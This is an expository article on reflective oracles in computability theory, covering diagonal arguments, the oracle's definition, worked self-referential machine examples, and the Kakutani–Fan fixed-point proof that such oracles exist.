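# Reflective oracles: how a machine can consult an oracle about machines of its own kind

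## Why an ordinary oracle cannot answer questions about machines that use it

In the theory of computation, a reflective oracle is a hypothetical black box that answers questions about the outputs of computer programs, including programs that consult the same box. No program can do what this box does. Researchers use it to model idealised agents that reason without error about a world containing other agents who reason equally well about them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) introduced the device to give game theory a foundation in which players are ordinary parts of the world, and later researchers have used it in theories of prediction and learning.

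Logicians have studied oracles since the 1930s. An ordinary oracle can answer questions about machines weaker than those that use it, but not about all the machines that do use it. This limit follows from a short argument about what programs can find out about programs.

### The halting problem

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules for reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. It halts if it reaches a rule that stops it. Because the table is finite, one can write it out as a string of symbols and give it to another machine as input. A universal Turing machine takes the description of a machine T and an input x, carries out T's steps on x, and returns whatever T returns.

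In one sense, then, a universal machine can predict every other machine. But if T runs for ever on x, so does the universal machine, and an observer never learns whether a result is still coming. Solving the halting problem would require a machine H that takes any pair (T, x), always finishes, and returns 1 if T halts on x and 0 if it does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a short proof that no machine can determine, for every machine and input, whether that machine halts on that input. Suppose such a machine H did exist, returning 1 if the machine halts and 0 if it does not. Then one could build a machine G that takes the description of any machine T and uses H to check whether T halts when given its own description. G halts if H returns 0 and loops forever if H returns 1. When G is given its own description, it halts only if H returned 0, which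 means that G does not halt, and it loops only if H returned 1, which means that G halts. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

Logicians call this a diagonal proof because it runs along the diagonal of a table with a row for each machine and a column for each machine's description used as input. G behaves differently from each machine T in the cell where T's row meets T's column, so G cannot have a row in the table, even though G is a machine if H is one.

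### Programs that use their own code

In that proof, G has to be given its own description. Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, removes this requirement. Any computable function f(e, x) can be read as specifying what a program with code e should do with input x. By the theorem, some program z meets this specification for its own code, so running z on any input x gives f(z, x).

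*Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) discusses eighteen results in which the theorem plays an important part, and gives its proof in one line. Let S(t, y) be the code of the program obtained by fixing the first input of a two-input program t as y. Let e be the code of a program that, on inputs t and x, computes f(S(t, t), x), and set z = S(e, e). Running z on x amounts to running e on the inputs e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x), or f(z, x). When students asked Kleene how he had found the proof, he replied, perhaps not seriously, that he had just "fiddled around".

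One consequence is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and prints its own description. Another, which matters for games, is that two programs can be written so that each has access to the other's code. The halting proof also becomes shorter. A program D obtains its own code, submits it to H, then loops if H returns 1 and halts if H returns 0. This kind of self-reference is an ordinary feature of programs, and a theory of prediction cannot simply forbid it.

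### Oracles and the ladder above them

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing considered what happens if a machine is given answers that no machine can compute. He supposed "some unspecified means of solving number-theoretic problems; a kind of oracle", and said only that it could not be a machine. By number-theoretic problems he meant questions that come down to whether a certain simple function takes the value zero infinitely often, and he included Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis among them. His o-machine is a Turing machine with one additional internal state. When it enters that state, it submits a question to the oracle and continues in one of two ways depending on the answer.

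Turing then showed that o-machines have a limit like the one he had found in ordinary machines. No o-machine can sort all o-machines by whether they print infinitely many digits, a question he used in place of whether they halt. Suppose one could. Another o-machine could then go down the list of those that print for ever, work out the nth digit of the nth machine for each n, and print the opposite digit. This new machine would also print for ever, so it would be the Kth machine on the list for some K. Its Kth digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

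The same argument applies to any oracle A that gives a fixed answer to each question, however powerful A is. Suppose some machine with access to A could decide which machines with access to A halt. Then a program D, also with access to A, could run that decision procedure on its own code, loop forever if the result is "halts", and halt otherwise. The procedure would be wrong about D, so no machine with access to A can decide which machines with access to A halt.

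Logicians call this harder problem the Turing jump of A and write it A′. An oracle for A′ solves it, but machines with access to A′ have their own halting problem, A″, which needs a still stronger oracle, and so on without end. Even if we combined all these oracles into one, it would still have fixed answers, so the diagonal proof would apply to it too.

Here, a machine's "kind" or "type" means the set of machines with access to the same oracle. Ordinary Turing machines form one kind, and machines with access to a halting oracle form another. Each oracle in the hierarchy can answer questions about machines of lower kinds, but not about the kind that uses it.

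The same problem arises in prediction under uncertainty. Solomonoff induction, proposed by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s, predicts a sequence of bits by combining all computable explanations of it and giving the shorter ones more weight. Kusum (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that an ordinary oracle does not place such a predictor in the same class as the processes it predicts. No machine with access to A can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the random processes that such machines can generate. A machine with access to A′ can compute those forecasts, but A′ also enlarges the class of processes, and no machine with access to A′ can compute the forecasts of the best predictor for the larger class.

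### Players who exchange their code

A hierarchy of oracles like this causes little trouble for a single reasoner studying a simpler world, but it becomes a problem when the world contains another reasoner of equal power.

In *Modeling Rational Players* (1987), the economist Ken Binmore illustrated the difficulty with a game whose players are Turing machines that exchange their code before play begins. A perfectly rational machine should then be able to predict its opponent, since it has every detail of the opponent's design. In the passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, Binmore grants that a universal Turing machine can do this, but says it cannot predict perfectly and "simultaneously participate in the action of the game". In this sense, he considered perfect rationality an unattainable ideal.

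If two players each begin by running the other's program to predict its move, every simulation starts another, and neither player ever moves. Simulation works if only one player tries it and the other's program halts. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, find the same loop in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to deduce which cup holds the poison from what Westley will have expected Vizzini to think.

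A player with a halting oracle can predict an opponent that is an ordinary Turing machine without running the opponent's program. If both players have the same halting oracle, neither can use it to predict the other, because it does not cover machines that consult it. Giving player 1 a stronger oracle from the next level of the hierarchy lets player 1 predict player 2 again, but player 2 still cannot predict player 1. The hierarchy therefore cannot let two equally powerful players predict each other, and most of the situations that interest game theorists involve equals.

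A related gap had already appeared in the study of repeated games, where economists often model players of limited ability as finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, observe that every strategy an automaton can carry out has a best reply that an automaton can also carry out, but it may be that no automaton can find that reply. A Turing machine can always find it. They asked whether making all the players Turing machines would close the gap, and found that it would not.

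Classical game theory avoids the regress by allowing each player a mixed strategy, which assigns probabilities to actions, and looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. When players randomise, a correct forecast of an opponent gives probabilities, and it can remain true even when players act on it. Fallenstein and colleagues accept this solution but object that a textbook game lists its players explicitly, as though they were a special sort of object. In the real world players are physical things, as rocks and clouds are, and a complete description of the world would already include them. Wyeth and colleagues also object that the theory does not explain why players who start with beliefs and revise them from experience should come to play any particular equilibrium.

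Resolving both complaints requires agents that treat their opponents as part of the environment and still predict them correctly. The reflective oracle makes such agents possible by placing the randomness in its own answers, rather than in the players' choices as game theory does.

### The definition of a reflective oracle

A probabilistic Turing machine is a Turing machine that can flip coins. On input x, it outputs 1 with some probability and 0 with some probability. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the machine may run forever. Suppose the machine can also call an oracle O, whose answer, 0 or 1, may also be random. The randomness in the machine's output can then come from both its own coin flips and the oracle's answers.

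A query to the oracle O consists of a machine T, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The query is whether T, run on x with access to this same oracle, outputs 1 with probability above p. We write O(T, x, p) both for the query and for the probability that the oracle answers 1. T may call O any number of times, and its queries may be about T itself.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, state the definition as follows. An oracle O is reflective if, for every machine T, input x and threshold p,

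- whenever T outputs 1 on x with probability greater than p, O(T, x, p) = 1;
- whenever T outputs 0 on x with probability greater than 1 − p, O(T, x, p) = 0.

When neither condition applies, the oracle may return 1, return 0, or choose between them at random with any bias. The two conditions can never both apply, because the probabilities of the outputs 1 and 0 would then add up to more than 1.

A machine might, on some input, output 1 with probability 0.5, output 0 with probability 0.3, and run forever with probability 0.2.

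| Threshold p | What holds | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | The probability of output 1 exceeds p | 1 |
| From 0.5 to 0.7 | Neither condition applies | Free |
| Above 0.7 | The probability of output 0 exceeds 1 − p | 0 |

The width of the free zone is the probability that the machine never produces an output. For a machine that is certain to output 0 or 1, the zone is the single point where p equals the probability of output 1. At every other threshold, the oracle's answer is definite and correct. Although each answer is only one bit, a program can use repeated halving to find the other machine's probability of output 1 to any desired accuracy. It starts with p = 1/2, moves to 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and continues in the same way. If a query lands exactly on the true value, the answer may be random, but the search converges to that value either way.

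The condition for answering 0 cannot be simplified to require that answer whenever the probability of output 1 is less than p, because no oracle could satisfy it, even by randomizing its answers. The two conditions are equivalent for machines that are certain to output 0 or 1, but the simpler one can fail for machines that may not halt. Suppose a machine L asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. If the answer is 0, L outputs 1 and halts; if the answer is 1, L asks again. If the oracle answers 1 with any probability less than 1, L is certain to receive a 0 eventually and output 1, so the oracle should have answered 1 every time. If the oracle always answers 1, L runs forever and never outputs 1, so the simpler condition requires the answer 0. The actual definition allows the oracle to always answer 1, because L never outputs 0 either. Consistency therefore depends partly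 on giving the oracle this freedom over machines that may not halt.

Each call to the oracle tosses a coin with bias O(T, x, p), independently of all other calls, even when the same machine or another machine has submitted the same query before. If the oracle instead tossed once and then repeated the result, a player's rival could submit the same query, receive the same bit, and so discover a move that was supposed to be unpredictable. With independent calls, the rival can learn the player's probabilities but not the outcome of the toss.

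Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle meeting the definition exists. This is not obvious, because the oracle's answers affect how the machines behave, and their behaviour determines which answers are correct. The diagonal proof does not rule out such an oracle, because it requires an answer fixed in advance that a program can then reverse. Even when a program reverses whatever the oracle answers about it, the oracle can meet the definition by tossing a fair coin to choose its answer.

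### Where the definition came from

Benja Fallenstein developed the idea in a series of forum posts while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. According to Jessica Taylor's *Forum Digest* (2015), the first post dealt with sentences of formal logic, and Paul Christiano suggested in a comment that Turing machines would work instead. Fallenstein's next version used them, with an oracle that answered 0 about any program that might fail to halt under some possible oracle. Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (January 2015) replaced this rule with largely arbitrary answers about programs that do not halt, which according to Taylor made it much simpler to build a version of Solomonoff induction using the oracle. The paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano followed, and MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announced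 it together with a companion paper on prediction by Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Taylor.

The definition has since changed. The main text of the 2015 paper covers only machines that are certain to halt, and an appendix proves that oracles satisfying the broader conditions exist. In 2016, Leike and colleagues made the broader conditions the definition and added the input x. Wyeth and colleagues, and later Kusum, use a stricter "step" version, in which each machine and input has a single crossover point. The oracle always answers 1 for thresholds below that point and 0 for thresholds above it, and may randomise only at the point itself. In the example above, the 2016 definition would let an oracle answer 0 at p = 0.55 and 1 at p = 0.65, but the step version would not. The two definitions agree for machines that are certain to output 0 or 1.

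## A machine that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts

The halting proof depends on a program that looks up a prediction about itself and then makes it false. Fallenstein and colleagues wrote such a program, a machine M, for a reflective oracle. M obtains its own code, submits the query O(M, 1/2) ("Does M output 1 with probability above 1/2?"), and outputs the opposite of the answer. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) summarize this on a slide in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* as "Ask oracle what I do and do the opposite".

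### Why the oracle must toss a fair coin

Let q be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to M's query. M outputs the opposite of the answer, so it outputs 1 with probability 1 − q and 0 with probability q. M always halts, so these are the only outcomes.

- If q is below 1/2, M outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. The definition then requires the oracle to answer 1 every time, which would make q equal to 1.
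- If q is above 1/2, M outputs 0 with probability above 1/2. The oracle must then answer 0 every time, which would make q equal to 0.
- If q is exactly 1/2, M outputs each symbol with probability 1/2. Neither condition of the definition applies, so the oracle may answer as it does.

A fixed answer is always wrong, because M always outputs 0 if the oracle always answers 1, and always outputs 1 if the oracle always answers 0. A biased coin also fails. If the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.6, M outputs 0 with probability 0.6, so the oracle should have answered 0 every time. Leike and colleagues point out that every reflective oracle must therefore answer 1 to this query with probability exactly 1/2. The definition allows any answer probability in borderline cases, but this case is borderline only when that probability is 1/2.

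A diagonal proof needs an operation that changes every possible answer. When the only answers are 0 and 1, swapping them works. When the oracle may randomise, its behaviour on a query is given by the probability q that it answers 1. Swapping the answers turns q into 1 − q, which changes every value except 1/2.

### A threshold of 0.3

For M, the oracle's answer and the machine's output are each 1 with probability 1/2, so they are easy to confuse. A different threshold makes these probabilities differ. Let R be a machine that returns 1 − O(R, 0.3). Like M, R outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

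If R output 1 with probability above 0.3, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, and R would never output 1. If R output 1 with probability below 0.3, it would output 0 with probability above 0.7, so the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, and R would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so R must output 1 with probability exactly 0.3, which means the oracle answers 1 with probability 0.7.

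The oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.7 to keep R's output probability at the threshold of 0.3, so 0.7 is not an estimate of how often R outputs 1. A machine can find R's output probability by querying nearby thresholds, where the oracle's answers are definite. It always answers 1 at 0.29 and always answers 0 at 0.31. For any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the same construction gives a machine that outputs 1 with probability p, and the oracle answers 1 to that machine's query with probability 1 − p.

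At p = 0, the oracle doesn't need a coin because it always answers 1, and the machine always outputs 0. Read literally, the oracle's answer is false, since the machine's probability of outputting 1 is not above 0. The definition allows this answer because the probability equals the threshold.

The same numbers appear in an earlier puzzle about belief. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky (2013) considered the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." The sentence is true if you assign it 29% and false if you assign it 30%. Christiano had proposed a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, but with slight uncertainty about what those probabilities are. A system using this logic assigns the sentence a probability of almost exactly 30%. It also assigns a probability of about 30% to having assigned slightly less than 30%,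 and about 70% to having assigned slightly more. R's oracle divides its answers in the same proportions. Christiano's logic was one of the inspirations for reflective oracles.

### A machine that agrees with the oracle

Now let Y be a machine that returns O(Y, 1/2), the oracle's answer about Y itself. Y outputs 1 with probability q. If q is above 1/2, the definition requires q = 1, and if q is below 1/2, it requires q = 0. If q is exactly 1/2, the definition does not constrain the oracle's answer. The consistent values of q are 0, 1/2 and 1. With a threshold of 0.3, they would be 0, 0.3 and 1.

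Each of these values belongs to some reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one can fix the oracle's behaviour on any set of queries and still find an oracle that is correct on all the others. If we fix the answer to Y's query at 1, Y always outputs 1, so that answer is also correct. The same reasoning works for 0 and 1/2.

More than one oracle therefore satisfies the definition. Y always outputs 1 with some reflective oracles and always outputs 0 with others. Someone who knew Y's code and the definition, but not which oracle Y was connected to, could not predict Y's output, but a machine with access to the same oracle can find it out by querying the oracle.

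A similar case in philosophy is the truth-teller, the sentence "This sentence is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) contrasts it with the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true". The liar sentence leads to a contradiction whether we call it true or not, while the truth-teller is consistent either way. In *Outline of a Theory of Truth*, Kripke (1975) observed that the truth-teller is not paradoxical but has no determinate truth conditions, because nothing outside the sentence settles whether it is true.

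### Machines that do not halt

Let N be a machine that runs forever without producing output. It has probability 0 of outputting 1 and probability 0 of outputting 0, so neither condition applies at any threshold. The 2016 definition therefore allows the oracle to answer 1 to each query about N with any probability. In the step version, N's crossover point can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

This freedom also affects some machines that always halt. For example, a machine that returns O(N, 1/2) outputs 1 with whatever probability the oracle answers 1 to that query. Two reflective oracles can therefore give different answers about this machine, even though it never queries its own behaviour.

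The contrary program D from the halting proof also has a reflective version. It queries O(D, 1/2), outputs 1 if the answer is 0, and loops forever if the answer is 1. If q is the probability that the oracle answers 1, D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q and never outputs 0. If q were below 1/2, D would output 1 with probability above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, which contradicts q being below 1/2. For any q from 1/2 to 1, neither condition applies, so the oracle can use any value in this range, whereas M allowed only one. At q = 1, D runs forever, like the machine L discussed earlier, so an answer of 1 about a machine that may not halt does not show that the machine will output anything.

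### A machine that estimates its own probability first

M makes one query and reverses the answer. Another machine, B, could first estimate its own probability of outputting 1, then output whichever symbol has the lower estimated probability. For the estimate, it could use the halving search described earlier, which queries the middle of an interval and keeps one half. *Bounded oracle induction* includes a routine like this that stops after a set number of queries and returns the lower end, midpoint or upper end of the remaining interval.

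B first queries the oracle at 1/2. If the answer is 1, the search moves into the upper half and stays there, so the estimate is above 1/2 and B outputs 0. If the answer is 0, the estimate is below 1/2 and B outputs 1. B's output therefore depends only on the first answer, as M's does, and the oracle must answer that query by flipping a fair coin.

Every answer after the first is definite. If the first answer is 1, the search tries 3/4, 5/8 and 9/16. B's probability of outputting 1 is 1/2, so the oracle answers 0 each time and the estimate falls towards 1/2. If the first answer is 0, the search tries 1/4, 3/8 and 7/16, the oracle answers 1 each time, and the estimate rises towards 1/2. After ten queries, the midpoint is 1/2048 above or below the true value, with equal probability. Both estimates are accurate, but B needed to know which side of 1/2 its probability lies on, and the estimate's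 side is random.

Choosing thresholds that avoid 1/2 does not help B. If none of its thresholds equalled its true probability of outputting 1, every answer would be definite and B would always output the same symbol. But its estimate would correctly favour that symbol, so B would output the other one, which is a contradiction. B's probability must therefore equal one of the thresholds it queries. For example, if B starts at 0.4 and makes four queries, its thresholds are 0.4, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.475. The only consistent outcome is that B outputs 1 with probability 0.475 and the oracle answers 1 to the last query with probability 0.525.

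### What a machine cannot find out

If T always halts and the oracle answers 1 at threshold p, then T outputs 1 with probability at least p. The answer does not show that the probability is above p, because the oracle may also answer 1 when the probability is exactly p. *Topological truth predicates* (Fallenstein, 2014) describes the same limit in the earlier version based on logic. There, a query names two sentences that cannot both be true, and if one of them is true, the answer shows only that the other is false.

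A program can establish that T's probability differs from p by querying more thresholds, closer and closer to p on both sides. If the probability is above p, the program will eventually query a threshold between p and the probability, and the oracle will answer 1. Likewise, if the probability is below p, the oracle will eventually answer 0 at a threshold below p. If the probability is exactly p, the program will search forever.

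No machine with access to the oracle can decide in every case whether a given machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Suppose a machine E could do this, always halting and never making an error. Then we could build a machine F that runs E on F's own code. If E answers "yes", F outputs 1 with certainty. If E answers "no", F tosses a fair coin and so outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2. E is wrong in both cases. The same argument rules out an E that always halts but is only more likely than not to be right about each machine, because F could query the oracle about E's answer, receive the more likely answer with certainty, and act on that.

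Equality is easy to decide in some cases. We have just proved that M's probability is exactly 1/2, and a program could print that result. But no procedure can decide equality for every machine. Christiano's logic has the same limitation, since we can use it to say that a probability is within 0.00001 of 70%, but not that it is exactly 70%. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's post, one of the creators of the logic called this a minor drawback and added that programmers do not rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers anyway.

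### Tarski's and Kripke's solutions

Logicians faced a similar choice over the liar sentence. In the 1930s, Alfred Tarski concluded that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) explains, he used a second, richer language to define truth for the first. Defining truth for the second language requires a third, and so on. The liar sentence cannot arise, because no language in the series can be used to call its own sentences true or untrue. The hierarchy of oracles avoids contradiction in the same way.

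Kripke objected that people who talk about each other do not fit into such levels. In his example, the White House lawyer John Dean says that everything Nixon has said about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean. Each means to include the other's statement, but in Tarski's hierarchy at most one of them can succeed, because a statement can only describe statements at lower levels. Yet it is often easy to tell who is right. If any of Dean's other statements about Watergate is true, Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate was false too, Dean's claim is true. Two equally powerful players who try to predict each other are in the same position as Dean and Nixon.

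Kripke's solution has one language with one word for "true", and it leaves some sentences neither true nor false. The construction starts with no sentences classified as true or false. Each stage classifies the sentences whose status follows from the stage before, until nothing more changes. "Snow is white" receives a truth value early on, but the liar and the truth-teller never do.

An oracle built on this pattern would give no answer to M's query, and M would wait forever. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), an excerpt from the paper on Christiano's logic, objects that languages like Kripke's have no way to test whether a sentence lacks a truth value, and that there is no limit on how many sentences lack one. When the subject is self-reference, many properties of interest are left undefined, not only contrived ones. Agents that reason about each other would constantly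 run into such gaps. A reflective oracle keeps all the machines on one level, as Kripke does with sentences, but it always gives an answer, although at the borderline that answer carries no information about which side the machine is on.

Solutions like Kripke's often face a revenge paradox, in which someone uses the solution itself to build a new liar sentence. For instance, if the liar sentence is neither true nor false, then it is not true, which is what it states. The corresponding attack on a reflective oracle would use a machine V that submits the query O(V, 1/2) twice to detect when the oracle is randomising. If the two answers differ, V outputs 1. If they agree, V outputs the opposite of that answer.

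V outputs 0 only when both answers are 1, which happens with probability q². On the borderline, V outputs 1 exactly half the time, so q² must equal 1/2 and the oracle answers 1 with probability about 0.707. If V makes ten queries and outputs 0 only when all ten answers are 1, the required probability rises to about 0.933. A machine that could recognise the borderline without error would produce a real contradiction, but the argument about E and F shows that no machine with access to the oracle can recognise it.

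## Machines that query each other, and the proof that consistent answers exist

When machines query the oracle about each other, whether one answer is correct can depend on the others, so all the answers must be correct together. Suppose machine M1 returns O(M2, 1/2), the oracle's answer about M2, and machine M2 returns 1 − O(M1, 1/2), the opposite of the oracle's answer about M1.

Let a be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to M1's query, and b the probability that it answers 1 to M2's query. M1 then outputs 1 with probability a, and M2 outputs 1 with probability 1 − b. If the oracle gives fixed answers, there are four possible pairs, and each contains one wrong answer.

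| a | b | M1 outputs | M2 outputs | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | a should be 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | b should be 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | a should be 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | b should be 0 |

Correcting the wrong answer in one row gives the next row, and correcting the last row gives the first again.

Now suppose the oracle can randomise. If a is above 1/2, M1 outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, so b must be 1. M2 then always outputs 0, so a must be 0, a contradiction. If a is below 1/2, b must be 0, so M2 always outputs 1 and a must be 1, also a contradiction. So a must be 1/2. The oracle may randomise about M2 only if M2 outputs 1 with probability 1/2. That probability is 1 − b, so the only consistent answers are a = 1/2 and b = 1/2.

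With other thresholds, each machine's output probability equals the threshold in the other machine's query. If M1 returns O(M2, 0.3) and M2 returns 1 − O(M1, 0.6), then M1 outputs 1 with probability 0.6 and M2 outputs 1 with probability 0.3. The oracle answers 1 to M1's query with probability 0.6 and to M2's query with probability 0.7.

### Consistent answers as a fixed point

We can find consistent answers for two machines by hand, but there are infinitely many machines, and changing one answer can make many others wrong. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that consistent answers exist for all machines at once by treating those answers as a fixed point.

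We start with any list of answer probabilities, one for each query, even if the answers are wrong. We then run every machine on those answers, work out how likely each machine is to output 1, and write a new list of the answers that would have been correct. If some list can come out of this process unchanged, its answers are correct about the machines that use them, so it describes a reflective oracle.

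For M, the machine that reverses the oracle's answer about itself, the only entry that matters is the probability q that the oracle answers 1. If q is below 1/2, the correct answer is 1, and if q is above 1/2, it is 0. A fixed point is where the graph of the new value against the old one meets the diagonal. A continuous graph that stays between 0 and 1 must meet the diagonal, which is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. But M's graph jumps from 1 to 0 at q = 1/2, so it can pass over the diagonal without touching it.

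No single new value at a tie works for every machine. Setting it to 1/2 works for M, but R, the machine with a threshold of 0.3, has its tie at q = 0.7, where the oracle has to keep answering 1 with probability 0.7. The proof therefore allows every value from 0 to 1 at a tie. On the graph, this adds a vertical line joining the two halves, and the diagonal crosses it at 1/2 for M and at 0.7 for R. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends Brouwer's to maps like this one, which can assign a set of values to a single point.

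### The functions query and eval

Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle with two functions. The value query(T, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 about machine T at threshold p. The value eval(T) is a candidate for the probability that T outputs 1. These values can be wrong at this stage. For example, eval(T) might be 0.9 even if T always outputs 0.

Running T to find its output probability might take forever, so each update follows T for only one step. The proof treats the contents of T's tapes as part of the machine, so T after one step is another machine with its own eval value. The new value, eval′(T), depends on what T does in that step.

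| First step of T | New value eval′(T) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary computation, leading to state U | eval(U) |
| Coin flip, leading to U with probability c and otherwise to U′ | c · eval(U) + (1 − c) · eval(U′) |
| Halt with output 1 | 1 |
| Halt with output 0 | 0 |
| Halt with any other output | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Query O(W, p), leading to U if the answer is 1 and to U′ if it is 0 | r · eval(U) + (1 − r) · eval(U′), where r = query(W, p) |

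The new answer, query′(T, p), is 1 if eval(T) is above p and 0 if eval(T) is below p. If eval(T) equals p, the answer can be any number from 0 to 1.

For M1 and M2, these rules give eval(M1) = a and eval(M2) = 1 − b. The rule for answers then gives the conditions we solved above. All four values are 1/2 at the fixed point.

### Why a fixed point describes a reflective oracle

At a fixed point, the answers agree with the eval values. It remains to show that the eval values agree with what the machines do, which Fallenstein and colleagues prove by induction on the number of steps, k. For every machine T, eval(T) is at least the probability that T outputs 1 within k steps. It is also at most 1 minus the probability that T outputs 0 within k steps. When k = 0, this means only that eval(T) lies between 0 and 1. If it holds for k steps, it also holds for k + 1, because the rules set eval(T) to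 the average value of the states one step later, and those states have k steps left. As k increases without limit, we get

P(T outputs 1) ≤ eval(T) ≤ 1 − P(T outputs 0).

The oracle meets both conditions in the definition. If T outputs 1 with probability above p, then eval(T) is above p and the oracle answers 1. If T outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p, then eval(T) is below p and the oracle answers 0.

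If a machine runs forever without flipping coins or calling the oracle, the rules require only that all its states have the same value, which can be any number from 0 to 1. The machine in the earlier example outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and runs forever with probability 0.2. If v is the value of the part that runs forever, the whole machine's value is 0.5 + 0.2v, which can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theory of learning among several agents, describes this as the oracle redistributing the probability that the machine never halts. The oracle's answers about a machine change from 1 to 0 at the machine's eval value, so the proof also establishes the stricter "step" version of the definition.

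### What Kakutani's theorem requires

Kakutani's original theorem applies to finite-dimensional spaces, but a candidate oracle has infinitely many entries. The proof therefore uses an extension that Ky Fan published in 1952. As Wyeth and colleagues restate it, Fan's version concerns a compact convex set K in a locally convex topological vector space and a map f that assigns each point of K a non-empty, closed and convex subset of K. If f has a closed graph, then some point x belongs to f(x).

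Here K is the set of all candidate pairs of query and eval functions, each written as an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1. Infinite lists of real numbers form a space of the required type if we say that a sequence of lists converges when every entry converges. K is convex because averaging two candidates entry by entry gives another candidate. Tychonoff's theorem implies that K is compact, which here means that every sequence of candidates has a subsequence that converges to a candidate.

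The map f takes each candidate to the set of candidates that the update rules allow as its successor. The rules either fix an entry at a single number or let it take any value from 0 to 1, so this set is nonempty, closed and convex.

To show that the graph is closed, suppose that candidates x₁, x₂, … converge to x, that y₁, y₂, … converge to y, and that each yₙ is an allowed successor of xₙ. We have to show that y is an allowed successor of x. The eval rules hold in the limit because they use only addition and multiplication. For the query rule, suppose eval(T) is above p in x. Then it is above p in all but finitely many of the xₙ, so the new answer is 1 in all but finitely many of the yₙ, and therefore in y. The same argument works if eval(T) is below p. If eval(T) equals p in x, the rule allows any answer in y.

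This step would fail if the rule required a particular answer at the threshold. Suppose it required 0, and take a sequence of candidates in which eval(T) is p + 1/n. The rule requires the answer 1 for each candidate, so the answers converge to 1. But eval(T) converges to p, where the rule requires 0. Allowing only 0 and 1 at a tie would close the graph, but the set of allowed answers would not be convex, and M would still have no consistent answer. A convex set that contains 0 and 1 contains every number between them, so the theorem requires that every answer from 0 to 1 be allowed at a tie, as the oracle's definition does.

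One could also replace the jump with a steep slope, so that the answer rises continuously from 0 to 1 as eval(T) passes p. A fixed-point theorem for ordinary continuous functions would then be enough, but the oracle's answers would be unreliable near every threshold as well as at it.

The 2015 proof left out a technical detail. According to a comment on Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles*, using sequences to check that a graph is closed is enough only if the space is metrizable, meaning that some distance function gives the same notion of convergence. The space is metrizable here because we can number all the machines and rational thresholds, so a candidate has only countably many entries. Wyeth and colleagues include this step in their version of the proof.

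Wyeth and colleagues also extend the result to machines with more than two possible outputs, which is needed for games with several actions. The oracle then has a crossover point for each output, and these must add up to 1. Separate yes-or-no oracles would not guarantee this. For a machine that never halts and has three possible outputs, they could place all three crossover points at 1, for a total of 3. Wyeth and colleagues ensure the total is 1 by making each eval value a complete probability distribution over the outputs. The set of such distributions is still compact and convex, so the rest of the proof barely changes.

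### Fixing some of the answers in advance

The same proof establishes the result we applied to the machine Y. For any set S of queries and any fixed answers to the queries outside S, some oracle gives those answers and is correct on every query in S. Fallenstein and colleagues change only the rule for queries outside S, so that the new answer is always the fixed one. Since these answers are constant, they cause no difficulty when taking limits. If S contains every query, the oracle is reflective.

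The answers outside S can be wrong. For M1 and M2, suppose we fix b at 1 and require only a to be correct. M2 then always outputs 0, so a must be 0 and M1 always outputs 0. The oracle is right about M2 but wrong about M1. If we instead fix both a and b at 1/2, both answers are correct and the completed oracle is reflective.

The version in *Multibit reflective oracles* has a stricter condition, but guarantees that the completed oracle is reflective. We may fix a set of answers only if, whatever the other answers are, the update rules allow a successor that keeps the fixed answers. For example, we may fix a and b together at 1/2, but not a alone, because if b were 0, M2 would always output 1 and a would have to be 1. Fallenstein wanted this control over the answers to show that every Nash equilibrium of a finite game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

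### Turning a finite set of queries into a game

For a finite set of queries, Fallenstein and colleagues give a more elementary proof by turning the queries into a game. The set must be closed, meaning that the machines in it submit only queries that are also in it. There must also be a limit B on the number of calls each machine can make. A set of n queries then becomes a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, 0 and 1. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, and any equilibrium of this one gives correct answer probabilities for all n queries.

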